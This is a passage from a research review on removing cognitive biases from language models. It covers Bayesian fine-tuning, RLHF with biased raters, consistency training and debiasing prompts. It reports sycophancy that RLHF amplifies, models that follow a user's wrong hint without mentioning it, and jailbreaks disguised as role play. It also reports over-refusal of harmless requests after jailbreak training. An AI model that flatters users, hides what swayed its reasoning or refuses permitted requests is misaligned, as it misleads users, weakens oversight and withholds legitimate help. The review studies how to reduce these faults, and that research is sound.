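| Shopping, Gemma | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| Shopping, Llama | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Shopping, Qwen | 43% | 66% | 69% |

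The percentages show how often the model recommended what the user wanted. Training on true choices optimizes directly for this score, but training on the Bayesian guesses produced better results in all nine comparisons. The shopping result is the most useful in practice, because shoppers' tastes are too varied for anyone to write an exact Bayesian program. Training on artificial flights still improved shopping recommendations, though models trained directly on shopping conversations did better, scoring 81–84%.

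These results came from full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. In a separate test, Gemma scored 70% on flights with LoRA and 76% with full fine-tuning, so LoRA keeps most of the benefit while using less compute.

The benefit was less clear with real people. When 500 people chose flights for themselves, the original models did well from the first round but did not improve after that. They probably started well because most people do want cheap flights, so the shortcut that had been an error with the artificial users was a good first guess. The tuned models improved with each round, but those trained on Bayesian guesses beat the originals in only some of the three model families. The Bayesian Assistant starts by assuming that a taste for expensive flights is as common as a taste for cheap ones, which is unrealistic. A developer who wants both a good first guess and improvement over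 rounds could start the Bayesian Assistant from the preferences of actual customers.

### Why wrong guesses can teach more than right answers

Suppose that, after two rounds, the evidence leaves a 70% chance that the user will choose flight A and a 30% chance that they will choose flight B. The Bayesian Assistant correctly recommends A in every such conversation, but the user actually chooses B in three out of ten. If a model trains on the user's actual choices in only three such conversations, B will be the majority choice about 22% of the time. The model may also learn to predict B from an irrelevant detail, even though the user's earlier choices gave no reason to expect B.

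The ideal guess follows from the evidence in the prompt, so every example shows the model how to get from evidence to recommendation. The true answer also depends on facts that the model can't see. With enough examples, this extra variation would average out, and both kinds of training would lead the model to favour A. With a limited number, the model learns more easily from the guesses. Unlike the true choices, the guesses also reflect the program author's knowledge of how users make decisions, which is an advantage only if that knowledge is correct.

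The same argument may explain some of the trouble with shares. Monthly returns in the test period had a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points, and past returns accounted for less than 1% of the variation after adjusting for differences between firms and months. If the training years were similar, the training answers were almost entirely noise. Gao and colleagues could instead have fitted a simple statistical model to the training years and used its predictions as the answers. These would have been much less noisy, but only as good as the statistical model.

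Noisy answers may explain why the tuned forecasts were so high. A language model writes a number piece by piece, and the researchers set theirs to choose the most likely piece each time. Shares rise in more months than they fall, so a model that first picks the more likely direction and then a typical size will nearly always forecast a gain, even if it has learned the full range of returns correctly. Averaging many randomly sampled forecasts for each share would test this explanation.

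### What the tuned models represent internally

A model could copy the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations without forming any estimate of what the user likes. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (October 2026), Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues looked inside Qiu and colleagues' models to check whether this had happened. They concentrated on Gemma-2 9B and measured how often each version made the same choice as the Bayesian Assistant. The version trained on the Assistant's guesses did so 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on true choices. The original model was near chance.

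Their mistakes also differed. When the version trained on guesses disagreed with the Assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the Assistant's second choice and 17% to its last. The version trained on true choices gave them 48% and 26%. The version trained on guesses also tended to be unsure in the same cases as the Assistant.

To look for beliefs, the researchers used probes, which are simple formulas for estimating a quantity from a model's internal activations. They tested whether probes could recover the Assistant's current estimate of the user's tastes. The probes could do so in both tuned versions from about the middle layers onwards, but recovered almost nothing from the original model. The mismatch with the Assistant's estimate was 0.25 for the version trained on guesses and 0.40 for the one trained on true choices, where 0 is a perfect match and treating all tastes as equally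 likely scores about 0.66.

A probe may find a belief that plays no part in the model's answer, so the researchers tested the effect of altering the belief. They replaced part of the model's activations with average activations from conversations in which the user had, for instance, a strong preference for short flights. They then checked whether the model's recommendation changed when the Assistant's would have and otherwise stayed the same. A model that never changed its answer would score 0.50. The version trained on guesses scored 0.77, while the version trained on true choices scored 0.52 or 0.54 (the paper gives both figures). Inserting random activations had almost no effect.

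The version trained on true choices also did not use everything it had learned about the user. When the researchers fed the tastes that the probes found in it into the Assistant's exact decision rule, agreement with the Assistant rose from 69% to 78%. The same procedure raised agreement for the version trained on guesses only from 84% to 86%, so that version was already using nearly everything the probes could find. Training on guesses had improved both the model's estimate of the user and its use of that estimate.

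The experiment on altered beliefs somewhat favours the version trained on guesses, because the researchers chose which layers and words to alter based on what worked best on that version. The other version's beliefs may affect its answers through different layers. Altering beliefs also had a smaller effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen, although the Qwen version trained on guesses still made better recommendations than the one trained on true choices. A model can therefore give more rational answers without clear evidence that it reaches them as the ideal program does.

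### Beliefs and decisions need separate targets

A developer also has to choose whether to train a model's estimates or its decisions. Suppose a forecaster must decide whether to issue a hail warning, and the loss is 2 for a false alarm and 8 for a missed storm. Warning is better when the chance of hail is above 2/(2 + 8), or 20%. A model that puts the chance at 60% when it is 30% will still make the right decision, so rewarding good decisions would not correct this error.

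Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this on Qwen3-8B, using artificial data, hail forecasts and clinical notes. They trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which it tries answers and receives a score for each, rather than showing it correct answers to copy. They based the scores on the true probability, which they could calculate in all three tasks. Rewarding accurate estimates improved the estimates, but improved decisions much less when the model made those decisions in a separate conversation. Rewarding good decisions improved the decisions but left the estimates almost as bad as before.

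Rewarding both skills, on separate examples, improved both. The gains carried over to costs that the model had not seen in training and to a new option of deferring the decision. A model trained instead to state its estimate first and then act on it did well in that format, but lost some of the benefit when it had to decide without its estimate in view. A developer who wants sound advice on many kinds of decision should therefore train and test both skills in the formats that users will encounter.

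Some current models may not need this training for simple problems. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors when they had to account for at most one feature of the data. They made mistakes with three to five features, and these came mainly from the estimates.

### Training for coherence when nobody knows the answer

In many cases there is no true probability to train on. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates a target from the model's own estimates. Suppose a model assigns an outcome a 50% probability. It also estimates that a certain piece of evidence has a 60% chance of appearing if the outcome is going to happen and a 20% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability after seeing the evidence should be (0.6 × 0.5)/(0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 75%. An answer of 90% would be inconsistent with the model's other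 estimates, whatever the true probability is.

The researchers used this method to reduce sycophancy in Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. They selected the 600 questions on which its answers were closest to coherent and fine-tuned it on those answers. Some prompts contained no opinion, some gave another person's opinion and some gave the user's.

Before training, the user's opinion would have moved the model's estimate from 50% to about 76%, while the same opinion from another person hardly moved it. After training, the user's opinion would move a 50% estimate to about 68%, and another person's to about 66%. The gap nearly closed, but mostly because the model now deferred to everyone. Its response to the user's opinion fell by only a third. Some response to other people's opinions may be reasonable, since they can be evidence. But a researcher who measured only the gap would greatly overestimate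 how well the training worked.

Coherence is also a weak target, because a model that is confident about something false can update on new evidence exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes and still be badly wrong.

### Which biases fine-tuning can remove

Fine-tuning has worked best where researchers knew the rule behind the data and could calculate the right answer to any number of new questions. Under those conditions, it greatly reduced overreaction in one-step forecasts and taught models to learn from a user's choices. It could largely override these errors even if they began in pretraining. Where only noisy outcomes were available, as with shares, fine-tuning reversed the bias but got the size wrong.

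Fine-tuning on rational answers has removed only narrow biases, where a computer can apply the norm. The conjunction rule is a promising candidate for the same training, because a program can check whether a model's probabilities follow it. The evidence doesn't show that such training makes a model more rational in general. Training on flights helped with hotels and shopping, but all three tasks require the model to infer a person's tastes from their choices. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Qiu and colleagues tested whether their tuned models had become less prone to anchoring or framing.

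No program can supply the right answers to most of the requests for advice that chatbots get, such as whether to change careers or how to word a difficult letter. Developers instead rely mainly on human ratings, which can also be biased.

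## Learning from human preferences that are themselves biased

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of preference training, goes wrong when the people who compare the answers share a bias. Suppose a chatbot writes two answers to the Linda problem, and three out of four raters prefer the one that says Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Standard training will teach the chatbot to make the same mistake, and probably to make it more often than the raters do.

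### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The reward model gives every answer a number, its reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how developers usually build one. They take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt. They assume that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability:

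P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the reward, and logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), which turns any number into a probability. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably raters choose the answer with the higher reward. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, raters choose A 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when β is 1 and 95% when β is 3.

Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. Only differences between rewards matter, so adding 10 to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. When the developers train the chatbot on these rewards, they penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour.

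### Why a fixed β can't correct a bias

Developers normally use one value of β for every comparison, which allows for raters who slip at random, for instance because they are tired. Random slips bring the share of raters who choose the better answer closer to 50% but can't push it below that, whereas a bias can. If 75% of raters choose the wrong answer, the rewards fit best when logistic(β × gap) = 0.75, where the gap is the wrong answer's reward minus the better answer's. The gap is then ln 3/β, or about 1.1/β. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 widens it from 1.1 to 11, so the wrong answer stays ahead. Hiring more raters with the same bias makes the estimate of the gap more precise but doesn't correct the error.

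One alternative is to give each rater their own β. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from the comparisons. An ideal rater has a β of 1, someone who clicks at random has 0, and someone who reliably picks the worse answer has −1. This works well against spammers, but less well against a bias that most people share. A rater who judges poems carefully may still fail the Linda problem, so the same person needs a different β for different comparisons. Also, reversing the sign of every reward and every β leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so the choices alone can't show whether the majority or the minority is right.

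Training the chatbot on the rewards then amplifies the bias. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this step. Training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e<sup>s × r</sup>, where r is the answer's reward and s is the strength of the training, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the original chatbot gives the right and wrong answers equally often, and the wrong one has a reward 1.10 higher. With s = 1, the trained chatbot gives the wrong answer 75% of the time, as often as the raters chose it. With s = 4, it gives the wrong answer about 99% of the time.

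Some evidence suggests that real raters' errors lean in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. Raters less consistent than the median gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, so averaging over everyone doesn't cancel their errors. Part of that gap may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

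### Giving each comparison its own β

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each comparison. A second language model, the judge, reads the question, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison then gets:

β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

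The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how steeply β falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, β is about 0.018 for a choice that is probably biased (D = 0.9) and about 0.982 for one that is probably sound (D = 0.1).

Suppose the two answers to the Linda problem start with equal rewards. Each label then pushes the rewards apart with a force of β/2, the slope of the training objective at that point. The three biased labels push with a total force of 3 × 0.018/2 = 0.027, and the one sound label pushes the other way with a force of 0.982/2 = 0.491, about 18 times as strong. The sound label's push weakens as the sound answer pulls ahead, and the forces balance when that answer's reward is about 3.6 higher. With β fixed at 1, the same four labels would leave the biased answer 1.1 ahead.

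The judge has to score the chosen answer, not just the question. Some raters get the Linda problem right, perhaps because they have studied statistics, and their labels are especially useful. If the judge only flagged the question as a likely trap, β would fall equally for all four labels and the biased majority would still outweigh them. When Horter and colleagues tested this on a small set of questions, scoring only the question gave 9.4% correct answers, about the same as a fixed β, while scoring the chosen answer gave 54.6%.

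### What the experiments found

The main experiment used 29 of the 30 biases in the Malberg benchmark, leaving out stereotyping. The benchmark's authors had intended it only for testing but gave permission for this use. The researchers reduced each question to two options, the least biased and the most biased according to the benchmark's own formula, and counted the least biased one as correct. They simulated all the human ratings by giving every question one label that favoured the least biased option and three that favoured the most biased.

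They used these labels to train a reward model built on Mistral-7B, a small open model, which they then used to train another copy of Mistral-7B. On 2,900 new questions, that copy chose the sound answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the untuned model. When the researchers used the same labels with a fixed β, the trained model chose the sound answer about 1.8% of the time. Fixing β at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1 gave the same result, as expected from the formula, and random values did no better. The labels were right a quarter of the time, so the fall to 1.8% also fits Shapira and colleagues' account of amplification.

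The researchers repeated the experiment with other proportions of labels:

| Sound labels to biased labels | Correct with β fixed at 1 | Correct with β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |
| 1 to a number that varied by question | 49.3% | 83.7% |

The decline from 82.7% to 53.5% probably comes from questions on which the judge was unsure. In this experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.4. If the judge gives a biased choice a D of 0.45 and a sound one a D of 0.35, their β values are 0.18 and 0.82. The sound label has about 4.5 times the weight of a biased one, so it outweighs three biased labels but not five.

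In the first row of the table, each answer gets one label, so the simulated raters provide no information about which is better, and the gain from 47.9% to 82.7% must come from the judge. In the next two rows, the raters' labels favor the wrong answer and the judge has to overcome them. The experiments therefore show that a judge can pass on its knowledge of biases through β, but not that the method recovers what human raters really wanted, because the simulated raters had no preferences of their own.

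A second model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0%. The researchers also trained Mistral-7B on the 205 questions that Zhong and colleagues had written about eight biases. It then answered 49.2% correctly, compared with 9–10% when trained with a fixed β. This was 8.3 percentage points better than the untuned model, but the test had only 21 questions, so that improvement could be due to chance. On 100 anchoring questions from the Malberg benchmark, the same version got 44.3% right, up from 37.7% before training. This suggests that some of the learning transferred, although random guessing would give 50%.

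To check for side effects, Horter and colleagues tested the main model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Its score fell by 0.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 1.1 points to no change. This is reassuring, but it is only one benchmark. The training also rewarded single-letter answers, A or B, so the effect on written advice is unknown.

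### How much depends on the judge

For the Malberg benchmark, the judge was another small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. The researchers showed it each pair of answers in both orders and asked which was more biased. It was right for 82.2% of pairs. The untuned Mistral-7B chose the sound answer only 42.4% of the time, so it may be easier for a model to recognise a bias than to avoid it. For the 205 questions, the judge was GPT-5.2 Thinking, which was right for 98.0% of pairs.

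Results for individual biases varied widely around the average. The smaller judge was more than 85% accurate on 21 of the 29 types, and on each of these the trained model beat the fixed-β version by more than 80 points. On four types the judge was less than 55% accurate, hardly better than guessing, and the improvement was at most one point.

Horter and colleagues are reassured that a poor judge did no further damage, but they are comparing with the version that used a fixed β, which averaged 1.8%. A bias type that improves on this by one point is probably still far below the untuned model's 42.4%. For biases the judge can't recognise, the developer would have done better to leave the model untuned. It would be sensible to measure the judge's accuracy on each type first and keep comparisons involving the types it judges poorly out of the training data.

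To test a less accurate judge, the researchers also added random noise to its scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%. They recalculated β but did not train new models. The correct adjustments to β were still larger on average than the incorrect ones, but the ratio fell from 1.84 to 1.12. The results for the four hard types suggest that a judge with 57% accuracy would do little against a three-to-one majority.

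The smaller judge also needed help, because it was wrong more often than right on some types of bias. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each type, 580 in total, to find the types it got wrong and reverse its scores on them. This takes few labels, but it requires knowing which bias each question tests. The benchmark supplies that information, whereas a developer with a million ordinary comparisons would have to get another model to guess it.

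Every question in the experiment also had at least one sound label, which ordinary data don't guarantee. Because β never falls below zero, the method can ignore a biased label but can't count it as evidence for the other answer. If all the raters of a question make the same mistake, their labels still favour the wrong answer, only more weakly. The reward model then has to learn the right answer from similar questions on which at least one rater resisted the bias. Horter and colleagues did not test this case, which is probably common because many comparisons have only one rater.

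### Inferring goals from irrational behaviour

The method belongs to a longer line of research on inferring people's preferences from their behaviour. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts writing a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student misjudged how long the work would take, but a program that attributes the behaviour to impatience might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that they can have more of them.

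More labels can't settle whether a rater's choice reflects a bias or a preference. Shah and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that any behaviour is compatible with any goal, given a suitable theory of how the person makes decisions. A rater who picks "feminist bank teller" over "bank teller" may want the more probable statement but misjudge the probabilities, or may judge them correctly and want the less probable statement. The label is the same in both cases, so the developer needs information from outside the labels.

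Shah and colleagues tested two sources of such information with simulated agents that moved around a grid towards squares with different rewards. Some agents were short-sighted, some were overconfident, and some also acted partly at random. A program inferred the rewards from the agents' movements, and the researchers measured what share of the possible reward a good planner could earn using these estimates. Across all the agents, the planner earned 67% when the program assumed perfect rationality and 80% when it assumed rationality with random slips. The planner earned 90% when the program first used examples with known rewards to learn how the agents planned.

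Without those examples, the program could still do well if it started by assuming that agents were nearly rational. When the researchers removed that assumption, the planner earned less than 3% of the possible reward. Learned models of how an agent plans were only approximate, which also reduced the reward. For a perfectly rational agent, they led to 86–87% of the possible reward, compared with 98.1% for an exact model.

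Like Shah and colleagues' known rewards, Horter and colleagues' judge and labelled examples establish what counts as a mistake, which the raters' choices can't do.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with several biases and had a program infer their goals from their behaviour. When the program treated a systematic bias as random noise, its conclusions could be less accurate than its guesses before seeing any behaviour. In many cases, the program needed to know only the type of bias, not its exact strength.

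They also found that a bias can reveal more about a person's goals than rational behaviour does, if the program models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned well ahead merged into traffic similarly whether or not they liked speed. Short-sighted drivers who liked speed enough tried to overtake by going off the road. The program removed about half of its uncertainty about drivers' preferences by watching the most short-sighted ones, but only 0.3% by watching those who planned furthest ahead.

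The same could be true of raters. Suppose a confident tone adds 2 units to the reward raters perceive in an answer. If 75% prefer a confident answer to a hesitant one, the perceived gap is 1.1, so the real gap is 1.1 − 2 = −0.9 and the hesitant answer is better. Shejole and colleagues describe a method of this kind by Ferrara and colleagues, which adds a term to the preference formula for each rater's bias towards certain groups of items. A shift like this can reverse a majority, whereas a low β can only discount it. But a developer has to know the size of the shift and can't infer it from the choices alone, because raters who overvalue confidence make the same choices as raters with good reasons to value it.

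No model of human error will be perfect, so it matters how much a small mistake in the model costs. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. In the worst case, a tiny mistake in the model of the person can lead to a huge error in the inferred goal, but only if the mistake falls on exactly the actions in the data. If the probability of each action depends on the goal in a sufficiently smooth way, then on average:

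(error in the inferred goal)² ≤ (2/c) × (error in the model of the person)

The error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The constant c is larger when the person's actions depend more sharply on their goal. Halving the error in the model halves the upper limit on the squared error in the inferred goal.

Hong and colleagues tested this with ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so a program that assumed expert play inferred the wrong landing spot. The program's estimates steadily improved as the researchers shifted its model from expert play towards the way these people actually played.

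This supports using an imperfect judge, but a guarantee that holds on average still allows large errors on particular biases. Horter and colleagues' judge was 82.2% accurate overall, but it made many of its errors on the same few biases. It was good enough for most bias types but almost useless for four of them.

### Overriding what people say they prefer

An obvious objection is that people's stated preferences can count for almost nothing because of a language model's judgment. In the Linda example, a label that the judge model rated as biased had about 1/55 of the weight of a sound one.

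Horter and colleagues acknowledge that this risks paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only in situations where decades of psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that a bias does more harm in a chatbot than in one person. A shortcut may save a person time, but people often accept a chatbot's advice with little questioning, so the raters' mistakes would spread to all its users.

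The reply is convincing for the Linda problem. A rater who wants the more probable statement and picks the less probable one has made a mistake by their own standard, and a chatbot that repeats the mistake does not help them. The reply is weaker for choices that depend on taste, where the supposedly biased preference may not be an error. A judge that has learned about loss aversion might discount every rater who prefers a cautious investment. The formula for β is not limited to questions with a right answer, so the developer would have to impose that limit when choosing which comparisons the judge scores.

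The reply also assumes that there is a true preference underneath the biased one. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt this is always true. In another dataset, one rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, and it is hard to believe that any of these was the rater's real opinion. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that people partly form their preferences while interacting with a system. Where no true preference exists, the charge of paternalism is weaker, because a developer can't override an opinion that nobody holds, but so is the developer's claim to be recovering what people want. The developer is then deciding what the chatbot should value, and should defend that decision on its merits. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and argues that human preferences are the wrong foundation for AI alignment.

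A developer can avoid some of this dispute by sending the flagged comparisons back to the raters. If a rater reads an explanation of the conjunction rule and changes their mind, the new label is their own correction and deserves full weight. If a rater reads about loss aversion and still prefers the cautious investment, the developer has good reason to restore the original label's weight. This takes more of the raters' time, but only for the flagged comparisons.

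## Training for consistency and correcting a model without retraining

Fine-tuning on rational answers works only where someone can calculate them, and correcting human ratings requires a judge that can recognise a bias. When the bias is a reaction to a misleading cue, developers can often use consistency training, which requires neither calculated answers nor such a judge. If a model answers a question well until the user suggests a wrong answer, the developer can train the model to give its original answer even when the suggestion is present. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and instead change the prompt, alter the model's activations while it runs, or have the model revise its first answer.

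### Consistency training step by step

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, applied the method to GPT-3.5. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about how an oil spill affects plants:

1. Ask the clean question. The model reasons that oil usually reduces the nutrients available to plants, and picks A.
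2. Add a cue to the question, such as a remark by the user that the answer might be B. GPT-3.5 now argues that oil breaks down and gives plants more nutrients, and picks B. It doesn't mention the user's remark.
3. Pair the prompt from step 2 with the answer from step 1.
4. Fine-tune the model on thousands of such pairs, so that it gives the reasoning for A even when the user suggests B.

The training doesn't require anyone to know that A is right, but it also preserves mistakes. If the model answered the clean question incorrectly, it would learn to repeat that answer whatever the user suggested.

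The researchers chose the suggested option at random, so it was sometimes correct. If it had always been wrong, the model could have overcorrected by learning to reject whatever the user proposed. They trained on 10,000 pairs, half of them with written-out reasoning, and added 10,000 ordinary requests with GPT-3.5's own replies so that the model would keep following instructions. GPT-4 supplied 64 wordings of the suggestion.

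### Training on one cue and testing nine

Chua and colleagues trained the model only on prompts in which the user suggested an answer, then tested it on that cue and eight others, using new sets of questions. For most cues, they measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the cue pointed to it. When the cue was asking "Are you sure?" or swapping the order of two items, they measured how often the model changed its answer. They also trained a control model for just as long on prompts without cues, paired with its own answers to those prompts, to measure how much of the effect came from extra training of any kind.

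| Cue | Before | Control | After consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user suggests an answer (the trained cue) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| The prompt shows the same question with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| An irrelevant fact mentions one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| A black square marks the right answers in the examples, then a wrong one | 52% | 34% | 21% |
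| Good bets pay off in the examples, but the final bet breaks the pattern | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| A fake earlier reply commits the model to an answer | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| The prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Two items appear in a different order | 51% | 48% | 49% |

The effect of the trained cue fell by 86%. The average effect of the other eight cues fell by 37%, from 43% to 27%, compared with a fall of 12% for the control. These figures are averages over eight training runs, so an unusual random seed is unlikely to explain them. Training with only one wording of the suggestion reduced the effect of the other cues by 20% on average, so varying the wording mattered a good deal.

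Consistency training can also correct errors that human raters would probably miss. In 27.2% of its answers to MMLU questions, GPT-3.5 gave reasoning that followed logically and supported the wrong answer suggested by the cue. A rater who didn't know the correct answer would have little reason to mark such reasoning down. Consistency training reduced this share to 15.1% and didn't require anyone to identify the errors.

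Because the target answers never mention the cue, training may also teach the model not to mention a suggestion that it still follows. In a sample of answers that followed the user's suggestion, Chua and colleagues found that 4% mentioned it before training and none did afterwards. That difference is too small to mean much, but a model is harder to monitor if its answers omit the influence of a cue. Gupta and colleagues cite a June 2026 paper by Imran and colleagues on this problem.

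These results are historical, since GPT-3.5 is many generations old. Most of the nine cues test something closer to hint-following than to the biases Tversky and Kahneman described, and none is a numerical anchor or a change of frame. The bets come closest to those biases, because they test whether a model judges a decision by its outcome.

### Matching activations instead of answers

A team at Google DeepMind repeated the experiment on newer models and added a variant. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained some models to reproduce their clean answers, as Chua and colleagues had done, and others to reproduce their clean activations. In the second case, training minimises:

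loss = average of ‖h(prompt with cue) − h<sub>0</sub>(clean prompt)‖²

Here h is the list of the model's activations at one layer and one word, and h<sub>0</sub> is the same list from the fixed original model. The average covers all layers, but only the words that follow the cue and appear in both prompts. Training on every word had made the models unstable.

Before training anything, the researchers checked whether matching activations could help. They ran the small model Gemma 2 2B on prompts containing a wrong suggestion and replaced its activations with those from the same prompts without the suggestion. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Replacing the activations in a single layer raised the figure only to 65%.

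The table compares the two kinds of training. The suggested answer was always wrong, and the MMLU scores are for questions without a suggestion.

| Model | Avoids the suggestion: before | Matching answers | Matching activations | MMLU: before | Matching answers | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
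| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

Both kinds of training made the four Gemma models 10 to 15 points better at avoiding the suggestion, mostly without lowering their MMLU scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model, had less room to improve. Matching answers made it 3.2 points better and lowered its MMLU score by about 1 point, while matching activations brought no clear improvement and lowered its MMLU score by 2.5 points. Matching answers is also easier to set up, so it looks like the better default.

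The training answers should come from the model being trained. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on clean answers that GPT-3.5 had written for the earlier experiment, Gemini's MMLU score dropped from 90.3% to 66.4%, and the model avoided the suggestion less often than before training. Answers from a more recent model did far less damage in a separate experiment on harmful requests. A developer who reuses an old data set may therefore avoid serious damage, but generating fresh answers costs little and is less risky.

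### Learning to ignore too much

A model that learns to disregard part of a prompt may disregard too much of it. The clearest evidence comes from the same team's work on jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request, for instance as role play. The researchers trained models to refuse the disguised request as they refused the plain one. This cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's compliance on one test of harmful requests from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the share of harmless, suspicious-looking requests it answered also fell, from 98.1% to 73.1%. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would fix this.

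The equivalent risk for cognitive biases is that a model stops using good evidence. In Chua and colleagues' training data, the user's suggestion was right only as often as a random guess. Real users may know more, and a nurse who says "I think it's the kidneys" deserves more weight than that. Neither team tested whether its models still used a well-informed user's suggestions. Jhang's comparison between a random number and the same number from a reliable source would be a suitable test, and a drop in both indices would suggest that the model was discounting good evidence too.

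A developer could also build the distinction between relevant and irrelevant cues into the training data. For prompts with a random or irrelevant cue, the target would still be the answer the model gives without the cue, while for prompts with a relevant cue, such as a measurement or an expert's opinion, the target would take the cue into account. Someone would then have to decide how much weight each cue deserves, which brings back some of the work that consistency training avoids.

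### Biases with no clean version

Consistency training did almost nothing to stop GPT-3.5 from being swayed by the order of two items. When the model judged which of two texts was better, its choice changed with their order 51% of the time before training and 49% afterwards. Chua and colleagues suggest that the training failed because the prompt contains no cue that the model can learn to ignore. The two texts have to appear in some order, so neither order gives an unbiased prompt.

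Framing raises the same difficulty. A description of the disease problem has to mention the people saved, the people who die or both. If the developer uses the model's answer to "200 saved" as the target for "400 die", training will make the two answers consistent, but any caution the first wording produced will carry over to the second.

Sometimes a developer can construct a neutral target. For framing effects, the target could be the model's answer to a description that gives both numbers. For order effects, the developer could ask the question with the two items in each order. If the model prefers the same item both times, that choice could be the target for both prompts. If its preference changes, the target could be a reply that the items are about equally good. These targets seem reasonable, but neither research team tried them.

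The method does not work for extrapolation, because the cue that misleads a forecaster is the recent trend, which is also the data. Deleting it leaves nothing to forecast from. Calculating the answer remains the better choice for these tasks.

### Debiasing prompts

The easiest correction is to add an instruction to the prompt. Such instructions did little to reduce extrapolation in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and on LLM CogBias their effect depended heavily on the family of biases. *CogBias* compared prompts containing a cue with and without a debiasing instruction. For judgement questions, the instruction told the model to "base your decision only on the objective facts and expected outcomes". With the instructions, accuracy on ambiguous social questions rose by 5.9 percentage points. As mentioned earlier, position independence rose by 40.5 points, while performance on judgement questions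 fell by 4.4 points.

Some of the largest drops in accuracy were on financial questions. Accuracy fell from 42.8% to 21.8% for hyperbolic discounting (the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards) and from 82.4% to 62.8% for the disposition effect, but rose from 17.7% to 24.3% for framing. Huang and colleagues suspect that the instruction interferes with heuristics that were working well.

A simpler explanation is that the instruction itself changes the model's answer, regardless of the cue. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the model's own answer to the control prompt, and the researchers added the instruction only to the prompt with the cue. Suppose a model allocates 60% of a budget in the control and still allocates 60% after a misleading cue. If an instruction to consider expected outcomes then makes it more careful and it allocates 40%, this counts as a loss of accuracy, even though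 the cue had no effect. To find out whether the instruction reduces the bias, the researchers would need to add it to both prompts and compare the answers.

The gain of 40.5 points has a similar weakness, because the prompts with the instruction also listed the options in a new order. For example, a model might always predict that living standards will "get better", wherever that option appears. If the original question lists it first, the model picks the first option every time and scores 0 for position independence. If the researchers shuffle the three options at random, the model picks the first one a third of the time and scores 0.67, a rise of 67 points with no change in its behaviour. Some of the measured gain may be real, but the experiment can't separate it from the effect of shuffling.

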